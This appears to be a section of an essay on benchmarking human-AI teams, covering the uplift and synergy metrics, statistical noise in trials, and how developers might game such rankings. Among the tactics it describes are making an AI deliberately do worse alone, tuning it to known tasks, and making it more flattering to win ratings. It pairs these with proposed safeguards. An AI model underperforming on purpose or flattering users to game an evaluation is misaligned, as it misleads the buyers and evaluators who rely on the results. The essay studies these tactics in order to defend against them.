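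Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.23. In experiments where the AI was stronger than the people, teams did better than people alone by 0.74 but worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People made the final decision in nearly all of the experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

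Riedl and Weidmann's two models may also change places depending on whether they are ranked by uplift or synergy. A blog post about their study, *Your smartest employees might be your worst AI collaborators* (2025), gives accuracies of 71% for GPT-4o alone, 39% for Llama alone and 78% for people with Llama. Together with the gains above, these imply about 55% for people alone and 84% for people with GPT-4o. GPT-4o would have the higher uplift (29 points against 23) but the lower synergy (13 against 23). The solo scores are secondhand, and the gains come from a statistical model that adjusts for ability and difficulty, so the reversal is only suggestive.

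Both scores also exclude tasks that nobody could attempt alone, which *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) identifies as a limitation of comparisons with people working alone.

### How to raise synergy without helping anyone

Developers have not yet had a public ranking of human-AI teams to game, so any account of how they could game one is an inference from Arena's history, arithmetic or weaknesses in existing studies.

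The simplest way to inflate synergy is to make the AI perform worse on its own. If the developer of system X lowered its solo score from 80 to 50, its synergy would rise from 2 to 32, although its users would do no better than before. Lowering the solo score below 50 would not raise synergy further, because the people's own score would become the baseline, so synergy can never exceed uplift.

A low solo score wouldn't prove that a developer had weakened its AI on purpose, because an AI that asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request will do badly on a test where nobody answers. Kulveit and colleagues count asking such questions among the skills that current tests undervalue. The organiser could run the solo tests itself and tell each AI to finish without help. It could also use the best solo score from any available system as A for everyone, so that a developer gains nothing by weakening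 its own. But then all systems would have the same baseline, and ranking them by synergy would be the same as ranking them by T. It seems better to publish T, H and A separately, along with the human time spent, than to pick one number for developers to aim at.

The choice of tasks also affects synergy. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a coding benchmark built from 45 problem templates, each kept only if leading AI models failed at least 90% of its problems. The AI models alone solved 0.67% of problems, 45 experienced programmers alone solved 18.89%, and the same programmers with AI solved 31.11%. Because the AI models alone scored lower than the programmers alone, uplift and synergy are both 12.2 points. Choosing problems that AI models usually fail suits the benchmark's aim of measuring what people contribute, but it means the result can't show how common synergy is in ordinary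 programming. On tasks where the AI scores 97% alone, synergy could be at most 3 points.

### Luck in a trial of 100 people

A developer could test many variants and publish the best one, as on Arena, but luck would matter more because people's working time is scarcer than votes. Suppose a trial has n people with the AI and n without, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the measured uplift is

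$$20\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

which is 4 points for 50 people per group. If a developer runs separate trials of ten useless variants, the best will appear to have an uplift of about 6 points on average, using the same multiplier of 1.54 as for ten copies on Arena. There is also a 22% chance that at least one variant shows an uplift above the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance.

| People per group | Standard error of uplift | Average uplift of the best of 10 useless variants |
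|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 800 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

If all ten variants share one comparison group of 50, the best variant's apparent uplift falls from 6.2 to 4.4 points, because chance variation in that group then affects every variant equally.

A large company can afford ten trials of 100 people each. If each person works for two hours at $50 an hour, the rate in METR's second trial, the developer pays $100,000 in total. An honest ranking costs more because the organiser needs about 700 people per system, or 14,000 for a list of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference between two systems.

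Having the same people work both with and without AI reduces the error. If their two scores have a correlation of 0.5, 50 people give a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 4 points for 100 people split into separate groups. However, what people learn in the first half may help them in the second, so the organiser has to vary the order and use different tasks.

### What happened in a large biology trial

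Real studies can be even noisier than this calculation suggests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that models the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

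The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That interval runs from a 26% reduction to more than a doubling, so a ranking based on intervals this wide couldn't separate a useless system from one that doubles people's success rate.

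This trial, the largest of its kind at about 22,600 hours of attendance, measured the combined effect of having several companies' models. Ranking the models would have required a separate group for each.

The trial also shows how much the choice of which result to report matters. On growing cells, one of the five tasks, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues reported both results, and had named completion of the three core tasks as their main measure before starting. A company that didn't have to do either could have advertised only the significant 17-point uplift.

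Leaving out unfinished work can reverse a ranking. In Collaborative Gym's simulated travel tasks, GPT-4o working alone delivered a plan 87.3% of the time, with an average quality of 0.591 out of 1. When it worked with a simulated user, it delivered a plan 74.5% of the time, with an average quality of 0.641. The team ranks higher if only delivered plans count, but GPT-4o alone ranks higher, by 0.52 to 0.48, if undelivered plans score zero.

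### Tuning, special versions and ratings

Developers could also tune a system to the tasks. If a developer knows that participants will repair a certain spreadsheet, it can train the AI to recognise the file and supply the finished repair. T and uplift both rise, although the system is no better with other spreadsheets. The AI's solo score rises too, so synergy is harder to raise this way unless the developer makes the AI deliberately do worse when it works alone.

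Just as Meta submitted a tuned Maverick to the leaderboard, a developer could supply the trial with a version that thinks longer, responds faster or has a larger computing budget than the one customers get. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's formula helps because it makes the budget part of the result. Sometimes a special version is the right one to test. Hong and colleagues, for example, used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, because they wanted to measure a risk. But a buyer would need results for the version on sale.

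A ranking of human-AI teams could also bring back user ratings. The win rates in Collaborative Gym depend on users' own judgement, and Kulveit and colleagues' suggested measures include user experience and a sense of control. Prolific says in *Beyond Technical Evals* that its HUMAINE ranking measures real-world performance, but the ranking relies on participants' feedback. Such feedback is useful, because a tool that people hate won't help them for long. But if an organiser averages ratings with results, a developer can raise its score by making the AI more flattering.

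In Hong and colleagues' study, participants' beliefs about AI diverged between the second and eighth weeks. Those with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### Choosing the people, the comparison and the training

A team ranking would also give developers opportunities that Arena doesn't, because the score depends on people as well as on the AI.

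A developer could raise its system's measured uplift by choosing the participants. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with lower ability gained most from AI, although those with higher ability still did best overall. Suppose a system raises beginners from 30 to 60 points and experts from 75 to 85. Its average uplift is 26 points if 80% of participants are beginners, but 14 if only 20% are. Randomly assigning participants to work with or without AI doesn't solve this problem, because both conditions would have the same mix of beginners and experts.

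Matching participants on their unaided scores wouldn't be enough either. Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to work with AI is separate from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at understanding what others know and think did better with AI, but not when working alone. A developer could therefore recruit such people and raise T without changing H. In the "bring-your-own-human" format that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab mentions as an option, choosing good partners is part of the contest. That would be a fair competition between teams, but it wouldn't show which AI would help an ordinary user most.

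Weakening the comparison group also raises uplift, because every point off H adds a point to U. An organiser could deny that group a search engine, give it less time or pay it too little to make an effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that incentives can greatly affect performance. It also warns of the opposite error, in which people in the comparison group use AI after hours or through a search engine. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the summaries in search results, but let the comparison group use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. Four of the group's 76 members still admitted to occasionally using AI.

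Even in a carefully run study, people in the comparison group may try less hard because they know they don't have AI. The risk is greater with people who dislike working without it, as some of METR's developers did. Using the same comparison group for every system would keep the ranking fair, but the advertised uplift could still be too high.

Training gives developers a third opportunity to game the ranking. If a developer's staff spend a day coaching participants to do the tasks with its system, and the comparison group gets no coaching, some of the uplift comes from the coaching. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone the same four-hour course on using AI before assigning them to groups. A ranking would need to provide equal training time for every system and give the comparison group as much help with its own tools.

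Even if every team gets the same amount of practice, that amount could change the ranking. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. It found tentative evidence that synergy was higher when people learned afterwards whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people got this feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. According to an earlier version, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), participants typically took part in only one session. A ranking based on first sessions would favour systems that are easy to learn, even if others are more useful after a month.

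### Safeguards and what they would cost

Each of these problems has a fairly obvious remedy, and some of the remedies are already in use elsewhere.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register every trial before it starts | Hiding failed trials, or changing the main measure afterwards | Registration could reveal unreleased products | Hong and colleagues registered theirs; a compulsory rule is an inference |
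| Publish every result | Showing only the best of many variants | Some developers would stay away | *The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed this for Arena |
| Have an independent body recruit and train everyone | Handpicked users, weak comparison groups and unequal training | Wages, and a shortage of experts | Inference |
| Keep the tasks hidden | Tuning to the tasks | New tasks for every round | Luo and colleagues generate new problems from templates |
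| Retest the released model with new people | Special versions and lucky scores | A second trial and a later result | Arena requires identical models; using new people is an inference |

A sealed registration that opens when the product launches would protect trade secrets. Unregistered trials are a harder problem, because a developer can run them with its own recruits and enter only the winner. The organiser can't stop this, but it can ignore those results and score the released model only on people who had no part in choosing it. This removes the part of the winner's score that came from luck, as fresh votes do on Arena, but not an advantage that exists only on tasks like those in the trial.

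Registration also leaves room for judgement after a trial starts. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for one task after the study ended, because the original had proved impractical. They did so before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the threshold to favour either group. A developer running its own trial would struggle to offer the same assurance. For a ranking, the people who grade the work and analyse the results should not know which system each participant used.

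Hidden tasks can leak because hundreds of participants see them and some will talk. The organiser could give each task to only a few people and publish it after it is retired, so that outsiders can check the grading. Writing enough good tasks would be a continuing expense.

Cost would probably push a ranking towards short tasks. Paying 14,000 participants $50 an hour for two hours each would cost $1.4 million. If each worked about 148 hours, the average for Hong and colleagues' participants, pay would total about $104 million. Results from long trials also go out of date quickly. Participants in the biology trial got access to newly released models twice during the eight weeks, and the results came out six months after the trial ended.

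Simulated users would be much cheaper than real ones. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on real conversations, which improved its estimates of how accurate people would be with AI. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* used simulated collaborators in 1,482 sessions and found that adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when nothing coordinated their work. But simulators may not get tired or make the mistakes that people do. Kulveit and colleagues would use them only to screen systems before testing those systems with real people. A public simulator would also be as easy to optimise against as Arena's AutoEval.

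Some researchers would question the need for a ranking. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and shouldn't aim for statistical power. This makes sense for a regulator trying to understand a risk, but a buyer can't learn from a description which of two systems helps more. A compromise would be to rank systems in broad bands. With 50 people per system, two systems less than 8 points apart would share a band, and a developer would gain little from a lucky point or two.

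### Why results should be harder to game than votes

Despite these weaknesses, measured results are probably harder to game than votes. Praise and headings can win a vote but can't make a broken program pass a hidden test. Padding would probably count against the AI in a timed trial, because participants would have to spend time reading it.

Measuring results also exposes mistakes that people miss when they read an answer. In the biology trial, the AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A voter without training in biology could easily have preferred the AI's quick, detailed answer, but that answer earned no credit in the laboratory test.

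This advantage is an inference, since nobody has tested the same variants with both votes and a trial to see which is easier to game. A researcher could do so by telling a model to write longer and more flattering answers, then measuring both its share of votes and the quality of its users' work. If its share of votes rose but the quality of the work didn't, the change would have fooled voters without improving the trial result.

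The advantage also depends on what the organiser counts as a result. If judges mark reports, long and well-formatted ones may score higher, even when the judges don't know who had AI. Records of behaviour can also reward the wrong thing. Arena's original steerability signal, for example, gave credit only for corrected mistakes. A system that gives people finished answers could lead the ranking while its users become worse at the work. Kulveit and colleagues propose testing participants without AI before and after they use it, which would reveal this loss of skill if it appeared during the trial.
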